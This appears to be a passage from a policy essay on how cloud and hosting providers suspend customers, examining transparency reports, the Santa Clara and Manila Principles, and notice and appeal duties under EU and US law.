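Companies compile their own DSA figures, and outsiders have found serious problems in them. Trujillo and colleagues compared the first template-based reports from eight large social media platforms with the 630 million statements of reasons that those platforms had filed in the Commission's database for the second half of 2025. The two sources describe the same decisions, so their totals should agree.

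For some platforms, the number of actions reported nearly matched the number filed in the database. Facebook reported 172 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms, and filed 184 million. But LinkedIn reported 4 million and filed only 150,000. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported about 30 million and filed 170,000. Snapchat reported only 2,961 actions that followed notices from the public, but filed almost 1.8 million.

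X filed no actions in the database that it had taken on its own initiative under its terms, although it counted nearly 21 million in its report. Trujillo and colleagues gave X's database entries 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score, and its report 4.67, which tied for the best of any platform. They suspect that separate teams prepare the two. A well-presented report is therefore weak evidence that its numbers are right.

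Gaps like these can greatly change the calculated reversal rate. TikTok received about 15.4 million complaints in the period and reversed its decision in 46.2% of cases, or about 7.1 million. That is 2.8% of the 259 million own-initiative actions in its report, but 4.2% of the 169 million in the database.

The database handles account suspensions particularly badly because it has no clear way to record an action against an account rather than a piece of content. Meta files more than three quarters of its statements under the content type "other" and labels all of these as accounts. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues review also found that platforms mostly cite their terms without naming the provision the user broke, as Google did with SSLMate.

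Some companies do correct their figures. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), for example, replaced a version published about a month earlier. But researchers found the discrepancies only because platforms must publish the same information twice. The database is for online platforms, and an ordinary cloud hosting service does not have to file its decisions there, so if a cloud provider left most of its suspensions out of its annual report, outsiders would have no second set of figures to compare it with.

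## Do the Santa Clara Principles fit infrastructure?

The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary standard for how online companies should treat people whose posts they remove or whose accounts they suspend. Many of their provisions would have helped Ayer and Boudih, who struggled to get an explanation or reach anyone who could reverse the decision. But the principles were written with social media in mind, and they offer little on how much the provider switches off or how long a mistake lasts, both of which are critical for a cloud customer.

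### The original principles of 2018

Human rights groups, lawyers and academics launched the first version in May 2018, alongside a series of US conferences on content moderation. They named it after the Californian city where they first met. Large platforms were already reporting how often governments asked for data or removals, and campaigners wanted similar openness about how companies enforced their own rules. The original Santa Clara Principles made three demands:

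- Numbers: a company should publish how many posts and accounts people or software flagged, and how many it removed or suspended. It should break the figures down by rule, type of content, source of the flag and location, ideally every quarter.
- Notice: a company should tell each affected user why it acted. The notice should identify the content and the exact clause it broke, describe how the company found it, and explain how to appeal. The user should be able to read the notice even after losing the account.
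- Appeal: someone who had no part in the first decision should review it, consider any new information from the user, and give reasons for the result.

### The 2021 revision

The Santa Clara Principles Coalition (2021) published a second edition of the principles in December 2021. By then, platforms had started making some posts less visible instead of removing them, and had relied more on software for moderation during the pandemic, when many human moderators were sent home. Groups outside the United States and Western Europe had objected that platforms treated users in their regions worse than users elsewhere.

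The revised Santa Clara Principles keep Numbers, Notice and Appeal as "operational" principles, intended mainly for the largest and most mature companies. They add five "foundational" principles for companies of any size or business model. Under these, a company should consider human rights and due process at every stage, publish clear rules, use reviewers who understand the user's language and culture, disclose any government involvement, and make sure its moderation systems work reliably. It should let software suspend accounts only when it has "sufficiently high confidence" in the software's accuracy.

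Governments should not use companies' moderation systems to silence critics. They should publish their own demands for removals and suspensions, and let companies disclose those demands unless secrecy has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate.

The new edition also allows exceptions to notice, "for example when the content amounts to spam, phishing or malware", as long as the company sets them out in its rules. GitHub had asked for this during the consultation, arguing that a detailed reply to someone running a spam operation can be counterproductive, partly because that person may never use the account again. GitHub wanted a similar exception for appeals, but the final text does not include one. A customer accused of phishing may therefore be entitled to appeal without getting an explanation to rebut.

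The consultation's hardest question was how much to expect of smaller companies. If the principles demanded too much, only the dominant platforms could afford to comply, and new competitors might give up. But a start-up that ignored due process until it had millions of users would be slow to add it later. InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, suggested giving smaller companies longer to publish their reports. The writers' group PEN America suggested a simple scale on which companies could rate their own progress. The coalition considered thresholds that would trigger extra duties, but could not settle whether to base them on number of users, market value, geographic reach or something else. It decided to treat the principles as a standard for comparing companies, expecting some to exceed it and others to meet only part of it.

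The Santa Clara Principles' flexibility makes them easier to adapt to a cloud provider. But their *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* measures a company's maturity by factors such as its user base, age, technical abilities and market value. None of these factors measures how many people depend on a single account. A hosting company with a few thousand customers could look small by these measures and still take a hospital offline by suspending one account.

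### Who endorsed them, and do they cover the cloud?

The Santa Clara Principles coalition lists twelve platforms that endorsed the original principles: Apple, Facebook, GitHub, Google, Instagram, LinkedIn, Medium, Reddit, Snap, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube. AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft are not on the list, although Microsoft owns GitHub and LinkedIn. Nothing in the list indicates that anyone had suspended servers in mind, even though Google's endorsement could be read to include Google Cloud. GitHub is the closest to an infrastructure provider, since other companies' software often depends on the code it stores.

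Endorsing the principles has not guaranteed that companies follow them. By the time of the consultation report, only Reddit had implemented them in full, and the coalition found Facebook, YouTube and Twitter "significantly lacking". Customers would therefore learn less from a cloud provider's endorsement than from the wording of its contract.

The 2021 Santa Clara Principles never mention cloud providers or web hosts, but some of the text is broad enough to cover them because it applies to any enforcement action against a user's content or account for breaking the company's rules. AWS's suspension of Parler over violent posts fits that description. A suspension for cryptocurrency mining probably does not, because the principles govern content moderation and mining involves no speech. A suspension for nonpayment is even further from their purpose. Taken literally, the principles would therefore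 protect a customer suspended for hosting threats more than one suspended over an expired payment card.

A provider could apply the Santa Clara Principles to every suspension. Some of the demands would need little change, but others depend on things a social network can do that a cloud provider often cannot.

### Giving notice

The duties to cite a specific clause, explain how to appeal, and make the notice available after the account is gone work as well for a server as for a post. Google failed on the last of these with SSLMate in 2024, when it told Ayer to write from an address it had disabled. During the consultation, some people also suggested sending each notice by two methods. The coalition left this out of the final text, but it might have helped Boudih, who almost missed AWS's first email.

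Identifying the offending content is harder for a cloud provider than for a social network, which can link to the post. The provider may know only that a server is using its processors heavily or sending suspicious traffic, and it may have good reasons not to read the customer's files. It can still say which server it suspects, what it observed and when. For example, it can tell the customer that "this server contacted a known mining service at 14:05", which the customer can investigate, instead of concluding, perhaps wrongly, that the customer is mining cryptocurrency.

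The provider may also be judging the customer's own moderation, as AWS did with Parler. Goodman (2024), in *A Principled Approach to Infrastructure Moderation*, calls infrastructure firms "meta-moderators" because they tend to ask whether a website controls its users adequately, and to act against the whole site if it doesn't. In such cases, a fair notice would have to explain what the provider considers adequate control. Apple comes closer to explaining this than the cloud providers do. Its app store rules require apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material, respond to reports, let users block abusers and publish contact details. Goodman found no such requirements at the major hosting providers. Parler had to propose a system and wait to see whether AWS would accept it.

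#### The people behind the customer

The revised principles ask companies to notify other people where appropriate, including group administrators, and to leave a notice where removed content used to be. For a cloud provider, "other people" could mean the three million users of a customer like Railway, and the provider may not know who they are. Protect the Stack, a statement by digital rights groups, argues that meaningful notice and appeal are "rarely possible" at the infrastructure level.

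This seems too pessimistic about cloud customers, who have accounts, email addresses and bills. It is more persuasive about their users. A provider might be able to replace a suspended website with a short message, but that would not help users of an app that fetches its data in the background. The message would also need careful wording, because a public notice reading "suspended for fraud" could ruin an innocent shop. If the notice read "the hosting company has suspended this service", the shop's customers would at least know that it had not closed.

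#### When the exception covers most of the cases

A social network mostly judges speech and treats spam and malware as exceptions, but they can be most of the work at an infrastructure company, as Akamai's figures show. A cloud provider that adopted the 2021 exceptions as written could deny an explanation to many of the customers it suspends.

GitHub's reason for the exception is also weaker here. A spammer with a disposable account may never come back, but a clinic whose website was hacked to host a phishing page will, and it needs to know which page to remove and how the intruder got in. Even if the provider wants to withhold the exact signal that triggered its software, it can usually identify the page.

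Companies that sell and manage internet domain names have a 2020 *Framework to Address Abuse*, described by Goodman, that commits them to act against malware, phishing, pharming (secretly sending visitors to a false site), networks of hijacked computers, and spam that spreads any of these. They generally don't act on website content, because disabling a domain takes down everything on it, but they make exceptions for grave cases such as child sexual abuse material and credible incitement to violence. This division suits a cloud provider better than Santa Clara's because it puts security work at the center. But it covers only when to act, so a company wrongly accused of phishing still needs notice and an appeal.

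### Hearing an appeal

Large providers, at least, can easily have appeals reviewed by someone who was not involved in the original decision. Under the revised principles, companies should also tell users how long an appeal will take and let them track its progress. Google Cloud offers a tracking link only to customers who can open the console, and it gives no deadline for deciding appeals. Its warning against second appeals also conflicts with the spirit of the rule that users should be able to submit new information.

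Reviewing an infrastructure account takes different knowledge from reviewing a post. Under the principles, someone reviewing a post should understand its language and political context, whereas a reviewer of SSLMate's account would have needed to understand why a certificate company was creating so many machine logins. A reviewer who knew only that the pattern looked unusual could have upheld the mistaken decision.

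Someone appealing the removal of a post usually remembers what was in it, but a suspended cloud customer may be locked out of the logs it needs as evidence. The right to submit additional information is much less useful unless the provider gives the customer some access to those logs, even if it keeps the servers off.

The biggest gap is that the Principles require a "timely" appeal but set no deadline. They suggest faster review for urgent cases, such as political posts during an election. Almost every mistaken suspension of a working business is urgent too, because the business's customers start leaving as soon as the service stops. A three-week wait could close an online shop, though it might be tolerable for someone who wants an old photograph restored.

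### Publishing numbers

A cloud provider could publish most of the figures in the revised Numbers principle, including suspensions, appeals, successful appeals and how many of those followed an automated flag. The principle also covers the number of accounts that a company restored without an appeal after noticing its own error. SSLMate's second suspension may be an example. A provider that reported only successful appeals would leave out such cases.

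The Santa Clara Principles count every account equally, whatever its size, and do not measure how long people wait. During the consultation, people asked for figures on how quickly companies decide appeals and restore content they removed by mistake. The coalition left out all measures of speed because it feared they would push platforms to remove posts too hastily. That worry is reasonable for removals but does not apply to restoring an innocent customer's service. A cloud provider that reversed every mistake could have an excellent record under the Numbers principle even if each reversal took a month.

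### How confident should the software be?

The requirement of "sufficiently high confidence" before an automatic suspension could have helped Railway, but the principles do not say how high is sufficient. The answer depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged customer really is abusive, *B* the harm that suspending an abusive customer prevents, and *H* the harm that suspending an innocent one causes. On average, a suspension does more good than harm when:

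p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose a flagged server is a new test machine, and leaving an attack running would do nine times as much harm as wrongly stopping the machine. The provider should act if it is more than 10% sure that the server is attacking. If the same signal comes from an account that supports thousands of businesses, a wrongful suspension might do nine times as much harm as the attack, and the provider should be more than 90% sure. The harms are hard to measure, and the formula leaves out fairness, but it shows why providers should not use one threshold for all customers. The formula also covers only two options, full suspension and no action. If the provider can isolate one server instead, the harm from a mistake (*H*) falls, and it can act on weaker evidence.

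The Santa Clara Principles barely address that choice. They mention proportionality mainly to say that companies should prioritize appeals against the most severe measures. A social network can delete one post and leave the rest of the account alone, but AWS could not have deleted one threatening post from Parler's database without interfering with Parler's own software. AWS can block a single server or file store, so Protect the Stack exaggerates when it says that AWS can deny service only to "an entire site or account". However, a single server may run a customer's whole business.

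### What the Manila Principles and the UN criteria add

Civil society groups published the Manila Principles in March 2015, three years before the Santa Clara Principles. The Manila Principles cover intermediaries in general, including internet access providers. Goodman prefers them for infrastructure because of this scope and because the Santa Clara Principles were never intended as a model for legislation. The second reason matters only to lawmakers. The Santa Clara Principles' *A Note to Regulators* warns governments against turning the principles into legal duties, but a cloud provider can adopt them voluntarily.

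The most useful addition in the Manila Principles is a duty to restrict only the specific content at issue, by the least restrictive technical means. For a cloud provider, this would mean blocking a file before blocking a whole server, and a server before a whole account. The principles also require a company to reinstate content when a user wins an appeal, and the accompanying *General questions about intermediary liability* advises companies to make sure they are technically able to do so. A cloud provider following that advice would not delete data while an appeal is pending. It might also need a tested way to restore servers, disks and networks together, which Railway needed.

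Goodman also reads the Manila Principles as giving infrastructure customers a hearing before a cutoff, unless this is impossible or impractical, but the text is narrower. It calls for a prior hearing when a company restricts content in response to an outside order or request. For decisions under a company's own policies, it calls only for a way to have them reviewed. If Google's software flags a customer without an outside complaint, the Manila Principles do not clearly entitle the customer to a hearing first. Extending the rule to such cases would be sensible, but providers would have to do so voluntarily.

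Other parts of the Manila Principles are more controversial. They hold that the law should never force an intermediary to restrict content without a court order, which Stanford CIS (2015), a centre for internet law, called "an extreme position". They would also shield intermediaries from liability for what their users publish. This could indirectly help cloud customers, because a provider that fears liability has a reason to suspend customers before investigating. But providers could still choose what they host, and ban uses such as gambling or cryptocurrency mining, as long as their terms are clear and customers can appeal.

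The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) offer a more general test, with eight criteria for judging whether a complaints process outside the courts is effective. The process should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights. It should also involve dialogue with the people who use it, and the company should learn from the complaints. Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011) explains that the criteria grew out of five pilot projects with companies.

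Ipieca's *Effectiveness criteria*, a guide from an oil and gas industry association, treats earning the trust of the people a process is for as part of legitimacy. The other criteria help identify practical failures in the cloud cases. An appeal process is not accessible if the form is inside a locked console, or predictable if there is no expected date for an answer. Google's repeated suspensions of Henry Harrison suggest that it was not learning from his successful appeals. The Santa Clara Principles ask companies to monitor the quality of their decisions, but the UN's emphasis on learning makes it clearer that companies should also use successful appeals to prevent further mistakes.

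The UN wrote these criteria for human rights complaints, and a company's lost sales may not involve a human right. The Guiding Principles call on businesses to help remedy harm they have caused, but a later UN report noted that the principles do not explain what an effective remedy is. A provider could run a courteous, predictable appeal and still offer the customer nothing for eight hours of lost business.

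### Should infrastructure firms judge content at all?

A procedure for judging content may encourage companies to judge more of it. This worries the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that helped write the Santa Clara Principles. In December 2022 it joined 56 other organisations in backing Protect the Stack, which calls on infrastructure companies to stay out of policing content, with rare exceptions. Several other groups that helped write the principles also signed, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19. They evidently did not think the principles would make it safe for AWS to police content as Facebook does.

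Their case rests partly on how blunt a cutoff is and partly on who is likely to suffer. Cloudflare refused to serve Switter, a site where sex workers could vet clients, and EFF points out that this decision attracted far less attention than the one on Kiwi Farms. Small or unpopular customers also tend to have fewer alternatives. Once a company has removed one site, governments may demand that it remove others, as Cloudflare says happened to it.

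EFF has had trouble deciding which companies the rule covers. It first treated Cloudflare's withdrawal from Kiwi Farms as a decision about infrastructure, then corrected itself because the forum had quickly found a substitute. In its revised view, EFF (2022) classed undersea cables and basic internet protocols as the most essential services, ranked payment processors and app stores just below them, and left out most content delivery networks. It added that whether a service is essential can change over time and may depend on a customer's resources.

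By that test, cloud hosting is a difficult case. EFF named hosting providers as basic infrastructure when it launched Protect the Stack. But a contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, argues that the law should intervene only where people cannot realistically build a substitute. He lists five basic rights, such as an internet connection and a stable domain name, but leaves out hosting, presumably because people can run their own servers. That may be realistic for a simple website. A company that has built its software around one provider's databases could need months to move, and it cannot move its data if the cutoff blocks access to it. The number of competing providers is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a sudden cutoff does.

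The best reply to EFF is that most cloud cutoffs have little to do with controversial speech. A provider that stayed neutral about content would still make mistakes about fraud and malware, and Railway and SSLMate would still have needed an explanation of why their services had stopped. Where speech is at issue, it may also be too late for companies to stay out. Tech Policy Press' *Is a Tech Company Ever Neutral?* says "that ship has sailed", because infrastructure companies have already made many decisions about speech.

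Goodman accepts EFF's main objections but thinks they are reasons to regulate these decisions, not to prohibit them. He wants a provider to go first to the website's operator, who can remove a single post and understands its context. If the operator refuses, the provider should look for the mildest measure that would work. It should act only on content whose harm is clear without much context, such as a credible threat of violence, and only if that harm outweighs the damage from acting. Goodman also wants published reports, an internal appeal and perhaps an independent body, though he doubts that companies would willingly pay for one with real power over them.

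This fits infrastructure better than the Santa Clara Principles alone because it starts with whether the provider should act at all. But Goodman underestimates how much a suspension can harm the customer, even if the provider can reverse it. He suggests that AWS could have suspended Parler to add weight to its warning, but AWS said it had suspended Parler. Even a brief suspension can stop a business for hours, as Railway found.

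Techdirt's *Against 'Content Moderation' And The Concentration Of Power* raises the more radical objection that moderation frameworks and "toothless oversight boards" make it seem legitimate for a few companies to hold this much power. An appeal to AWS does leave AWS in charge. But breaking up or replacing the large providers would take years, and a business that loses its servers needs someone to review the decision immediately. A fair appeal could also expose abuses of power by forcing the provider to give reasons that others can criticise.

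*Cloud Access Restrictions and Content Moderation*, a 2022 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, urges cloud providers to draw on the Santa Clara Principles and the EU's Digital Services Act. It recommends that they consult the public before changing their moderation policies, disclose government requests wherever the law allows, and let both customers and their users challenge removals. Consultation might have helped before Google extended its restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, because a customer could have asked what happens when an agent breaks a rule without being told to.

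Carnegie also tells providers not to restrict access except under "agreed-upon public standards", while acknowledging that no such agreement exists. A provider that followed this advice strictly could not act in many cases, and a looser reading would leave it using its own rules. Letting every user appeal could also create a problem, because if a provider suspended Railway, millions of people would have a reason to complain but few would know anything about the alleged abuse. It would make more sense to have Railway appeal and let its users report urgent harm, such as a clinic losing access to its appointments. Those reports could get the appeal reviewed sooner without requiring the provider to decide the same question millions of times.

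## What does the law require?

A cloud provider can ignore the Santa Clara Principles without penalty, but EU law imposes some similar duties. A provider that suspends an EU customer because of something the customer stored generally has to explain why. It usually doesn't have to offer an appeal, and it may not have to explain suspensions for other reasons, such as an unpaid bill. US law leaves almost all of this to the contract between the provider and the customer.

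### Where cloud providers fall in the Digital Services Act

The DSA covers companies that offer intermediary services in the EU, wherever they are based, and it protects business customers as well as consumers. The duties in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) depend on the kind of service:

| Duty | All intermediaries | Hosting services | Online platforms |
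|---|---|---|---|
| Publish restrictions and apply them fairly (Article 14) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report every year on content moderation (Article 15) | Yes, except small firms | Yes, except small firms | Yes, except small firms |
| Give a statement of reasons (Article 17) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run an internal complaint system (Article 20) | No | No | Yes, except small firms |
| Take part in outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | No | No | Yes, except small firms |

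Cloud computing and web hosting count as hosting services because they store information at a customer's request. An online platform, such as a social network, also makes that information available to the public. Most cloud services are not platforms under the law's recitals, which explain its purpose and help courts interpret it. Under recital 13, a cloud service that acts as infrastructure for someone else's website or app does not publish the content itself. If a newspaper's website runs on AWS, the newspaper publishes the articles and AWS only stores them. AWS would therefore owe the newspaper a statement of reasons for removing an article, but not an internal appeal or outside dispute settlement.

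The classification applies to each service separately. Google has to run a complaint system for YouTube, but probably not for the servers it rents out through Google Cloud. A cloud company that lets customers publish files in a public gallery might be running a platform, unless the gallery is only a minor feature of its storage service.

Some infrastructure companies owe even less. Recital 29 classifies content delivery networks and reverse proxies, the kind of service Cloudflare provides, as "caching" services. If Cloudflare blocked a European forum as it blocked Kiwi Farms, it would have to apply its published rules fairly but probably wouldn't have to give the forum a statement of reasons.

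Article 14 requires every intermediary to describe in its terms how it restricts customers' information, including its use of algorithms and human review. The intermediary must enforce those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. If a provider shut down a company's whole account over one infected file when it could have blocked only that file, it might struggle to show that this was proportionate.

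Article 12 also requires every intermediary to give customers a direct, quick way to contact it that does not rely solely on automated tools. This could help an EU customer who, like SSLMate's founder, struggles to reach anyone at the provider. But Article 12 does not require the person who answers to have the authority to lift the suspension.

EU countries may have little power to fill gaps in the DSA with national laws. Under recital 9, they should not add national requirements on matters the DSA already covers. A national law giving cloud customers a right to appeal content decisions could therefore face a legal challenge.

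### What a statement of reasons must contain

Article 17 sets a much higher standard than the contracts of AWS and Google Cloud. The provider must tell the customer:

- what it has restricted and, where relevant, for how long;
- the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on an outside report;
- whether software detected the content or helped make the decision;
- which law or contract term the content breaks, and why;
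- how the customer can contest the decision.

Article 17 requires the explanation to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible and to arrive by the time the restriction takes effect. Google told SSLMate only that it had violated the terms of service. A notice like that would fail most of these requirements if Article 17 applied. But the article does not require advance warning, time to fix the violation or continued access to data.

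Article 17 exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which recital 55 connects to manipulation such as bots and fake accounts. This exemption is narrower than the Santa Clara exception for spam, phishing and malware, so a clinic whose hacked website hosts a single phishing page should still get an explanation. A provider also has no general right to withhold an explanation for fear of helping an abuser, although it could probably withhold the technical details of its detection system.

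A customer who gets no reasons can complain to the national regulator, which can seek or impose a fine of up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. The customer can also go to court and claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA. Those losses may be much smaller than the losses from the suspension itself. If the provider had good grounds to suspend but gave no reasons, the customer would have to show how the lack of reasons added to its losses, for instance by preventing a repair that would have taken an hour.

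Courts have begun to enforce these rules against platforms. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had breached Articles 12 and 17 after it restricted the visibility of a user, Danny Mekić, without properly explaining why. Both articles also bind cloud providers, but a cloud provider can raise a defence that X could not.

### Four suspensions and the gap in Article 17

Under the opening words of Article 17, a provider owes reasons when it acts on the ground that information provided by the customer is illegal or incompatible with its terms. This covers suspending a whole account as well as deleting a file, but the ground has to concern the customer's information. Many cloud suspensions concern payment, identity or what a server is doing, so a provider can argue in its defence that Article 17 doesn't require it to give reasons for them.

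#### Illegal content on a customer's server

If an EU company stores unlawful images on a rented server and the provider suspends its account after an outsider reports them, the provider must tell the company why. The explanation should normally leave out the complainant's name, unless it is needed to show why the content is illegal, as in a copyright dispute.

The answer is a little less certain if one of the company's own users uploaded the images. The company did not create them, but its software sent them to the provider for storage. A court would probably treat them as information the company provided, since otherwise most businesses that host other people's content would lose their right to an explanation. The user would probably get no explanation from the cloud provider, which must give reasons only to people whose electronic contact details it knows.

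#### A hijacked account

If an intruder uses a stolen key to put a phishing page on the customer's server, the provider would have a weak argument that the intruder, not the customer, provided the information. The page came through the customer's account, and when the provider decides to act, it often cannot tell who uploaded the page. Denying reasons to the victim of the intrusion would also defeat much of the article's purpose.

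Cryptocurrency mining is harder to classify. The mining program is a file, so a customer could argue that the provider objected to information stored in the account. The provider could answer that it never examined the file and acted because the server's processors were unusually busy. If a provider suspends an account only because it found the customer's key in public code, it has not objected to any content, so it would probably owe no reasons under Article 17, even though the customer urgently needs to know which key leaked.

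#### An unpaid bill

Article 17 does not require a provider to give reasons for suspending a customer over an unpaid bill, because the provider's complaint has nothing to do with the customer's information. Recital 54 doesn't extend the duty to explain to debts. It applies that duty "irrespective of the reasons for the decision", but this refers to whether the content was illegal or broke the provider's terms. The customer has to rely on the contract and on national law, which may require notice before a company stops providing a service.

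#### A forbidden AI training run

Suppose a provider's terms forbid customers to train AI models designed for cyberattacks, and the provider suspends an account because it suspects the customer of doing so. The law is unsettled on whether the provider must give the customer its reasons.

The customer could argue that a training run consists of code and data that it uploaded, and that the provider has judged these incompatible with its terms. The provider could reply that it objects to the computation, since the same code and data might be acceptable in a smaller run or an approved security project. The customer would have a much better claim if the provider had found forbidden material in the training data than if it had only seen many chips running for weeks.

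The right to an explanation may also depend on whether the training breaks the law. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that is illegal in relation to an activity, so the code for an illegal training run might qualify. The corresponding wording on breaches of a provider's terms covers only the information itself, not a related activity. A customer accused of breaking the law could therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than one accused of breaking a contract, which is hard to justify as policy.

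It is unclear whether renting out processors counts as hosting at all. Recital 29 gives cloud computing as an example of hosting, but makes the classification depend on what each service technically does. A customer who keeps a model and its data on the provider's disks is clearly using storage, but one who only runs data through rented chips and keeps nothing there has a weaker case that the service is hosting.

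The narrower reading of Article 17 fits its wording better, but the broader one better serves recital 54's purpose of helping people contest decisions that harm them. Until a court decides, providers have an incentive to describe a suspension as a security or account matter, because they may then not have to explain it.

### The 30-day rule for business users

Regulation 2019/1150, often called the platform-to-business (P2B) regulation, gives some business users more protection than the DSA. A provider that restricts or suspends a business user must give its reasons before or when the restriction takes effect. If it terminates the whole service, it must give reasons at least 30 days in advance. The provider must let the business clarify the facts through an internal complaint process, although small providers do not have to run one. If the provider reverses its decision, it must reinstate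 the business without undue delay and restore its access to data.

The 30-day notice period does not apply if the law requires faster action, if national law allows termination for an imperative reason, or if the provider can show that the business repeatedly broke its terms. Even with these exceptions, such a rule would have protected Parler far better than its contract with AWS, under which it got about 31 hours' notice.

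Cloud customers rarely qualify, however. Apart from some rules for search engines, the regulation covers only services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers and which help the two start transactions with each other, such as online marketplaces and app stores. A Spanish company that sells shoes through Amazon's marketplace gets the 30 days' notice, but not if it sells them through its own website on servers rented from AWS, even though losing the servers could hurt it just as much.

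Even this limited protection may shrink, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. The 30-day rule is not obsolete, since the DSA contains no equivalent notice period. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) justifies the repeal in general terms, on the grounds that newer rules for online platforms are clearer and more ambitious and have made some older ones obsolete.

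EU governments want to keep part of the P2B regulation. The compromise in the Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), would preserve some of the regulation's provisions and review them every three years. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). But the European Parliament has paused its negotiations because its largest political group is divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article dated 7 December 2026 from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The regulation therefore remains in force for now.

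### Unfair terms under the Data Act

The Data Act, an EU law that has mostly applied since September 2025, could help a customer who has lost access to its own data. Under Article 13, a business is not bound by an unfair term that the other side imposed on it, if the term concerns access to data or liability for data-related duties. A term is always unfair if it excludes liability for gross negligence or gives the party that wrote it the exclusive right to interpret the contract.

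The article also lists terms that courts must presume unfair unless the stronger party proves otherwise. One prevents a business from getting a copy of its data during the contract or for a reasonable time afterwards. Another allows termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. An EU customer could use these presumptions to challenge a clause that lets a provider block access to the customer's data during a dispute over a small bill. The provider would have a stronger case for blocking access if the data included malware or if access would let an intruder back in.

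The hardest part is showing that the provider imposed the term. The business must have tried to negotiate the term and failed to influence it. Under the Data Act's recitals, a term that one side supplies and the other simply accepts does not count as imposed. Most small cloud customers never ask for a change, so they may fall outside a rule designed for businesses with little bargaining power. Before signing, a customer could write to the provider and ask it to change the suspension clause. If the provider refused, the customer would at least have evidence that it tried to negotiate.

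Article 13 also covers only terms related to data. It might help a customer recover a database, but it probably wouldn't require the provider to restart a server. Separate rules in the Data Act help customers move to another cloud and give them at least 30 days to retrieve their data after the move. These rules protect customers who decide to leave, and it is unclear how far a suspended customer could rely on them.

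The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus could also change this law. It would exempt small businesses from some of the switching rules, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal also includes standard clauses for cloud contracts, which could make fairer suspension terms more common, but only if providers choose to use them.

### Contract and Section 230 in the United States

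No general federal law requires a US cloud provider to warn a customer, explain a suspension or hear an appeal. A customer can sue for breach of contract, but providers make few promises in their standard terms. US contract law also implies a duty of good faith, which can stop a provider from using its discretion dishonestly. Courts generally will not use this duty to override a right that the contract expressly gives, such as the right to suspend immediately.

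Section 230, a federal law passed in 1996, gives providers a second defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that in good faith restrict access to material they consider objectionable. Cloud providers can qualify because the law covers any service that lets multiple users access a computer server.

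*Online Account Terminations/Content Removals* (Goldman and Miers, 2021) examined 62 US court cases in which people sued online services for removing their accounts or content. Goldman is a law professor at Santa Clara University, and Miers was working on policy at Google. The services won every case that reached a final outcome, and about 90% of the cases ended in their favour at an early stage, usually when the judge dismissed the claim. More than half of the plaintiffs had no lawyer, but those who had one did no better.

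Section 230 succeeded as a defence in fewer than half of the cases. Services also relied on the First Amendment, which restricts the government, not private companies, and on protective clauses in their own terms. This suggests that repealing Section 230 would not help suspended customers much, since a provider could still rely on its contract. The contract was enough for the judge to reject Parler's argument about the 30-day cure period.

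The study is less useful for predicting how courts would treat a mistaken cloud suspension. Most of its cases involved Facebook, YouTube or Twitter, and Goldman and Miers warn that their collection does not support statistically reliable conclusions. A business like Railway can also show financial losses that an ordinary Twitter user can't. Section 230 is a less natural defence if the provider acted over a payment or a suspected false identity, because neither decision is much like publishing. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 does not block a claim that a company broke a contractual promise. A cloud customer could use this ruling if they could identify a promise that the provider had broken.

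### Florida and Texas demand explanations

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that required large social media companies to explain individual decisions and restricted what they could remove. Both states were responding to complaints that these companies discriminated against conservatives.

Florida required companies to send a written notice within seven days of a removal or ban. The company had to give a "thorough rationale" and explain how it became aware of the content, including any algorithm it used. A user who received no notice could seek up to $100,000 in damages for each claim. The company also had to let banned users retrieve their data for at least 60 days, which many suspended cloud customers need to do.

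A Texas law required any platform with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to tell users why it had removed their content and to decide any appeal within 14 working days. The platform did not have to give notice if it knew the content was connected to an ongoing police investigation.

The Texas law was clearly about social media. Florida's definition was much broader and, like the one in Section 230, included services that let multiple users access a computer server. Read literally, it could cover a large cloud provider, although legislators do not seem to have intended that.

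NetChoice, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, challenged both laws with another industry group. In 2022, a federal appeals court blocked Florida's explanation rule as too burdensome but did not block the 60-day data rule. Later that year, another appeals court upheld the Texas law, including its notice and appeal rules.

The Supreme Court considered the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and set aside both rulings because the lower courts had not worked out the full range of services and activities each law covered. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts in a feed, and that the First Amendment protects this activity. For the explanation rules, the lower courts had to ask whether the required disclosures would "unduly burden expression".

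The test comes from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. It lets a state require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court did not decide whether either state's explanation rule passed, and sent both cases back to the lower courts. In November 2024 the appeals court returned the Texas case to the trial judge to establish the facts.

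Two months earlier, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a third appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A notice reading "this server sent 40,000 spam emails on Tuesday" is much easier to defend as factual. A law limited to such notices might therefore survive even if courts struck down broader duties to explain moderation policy.

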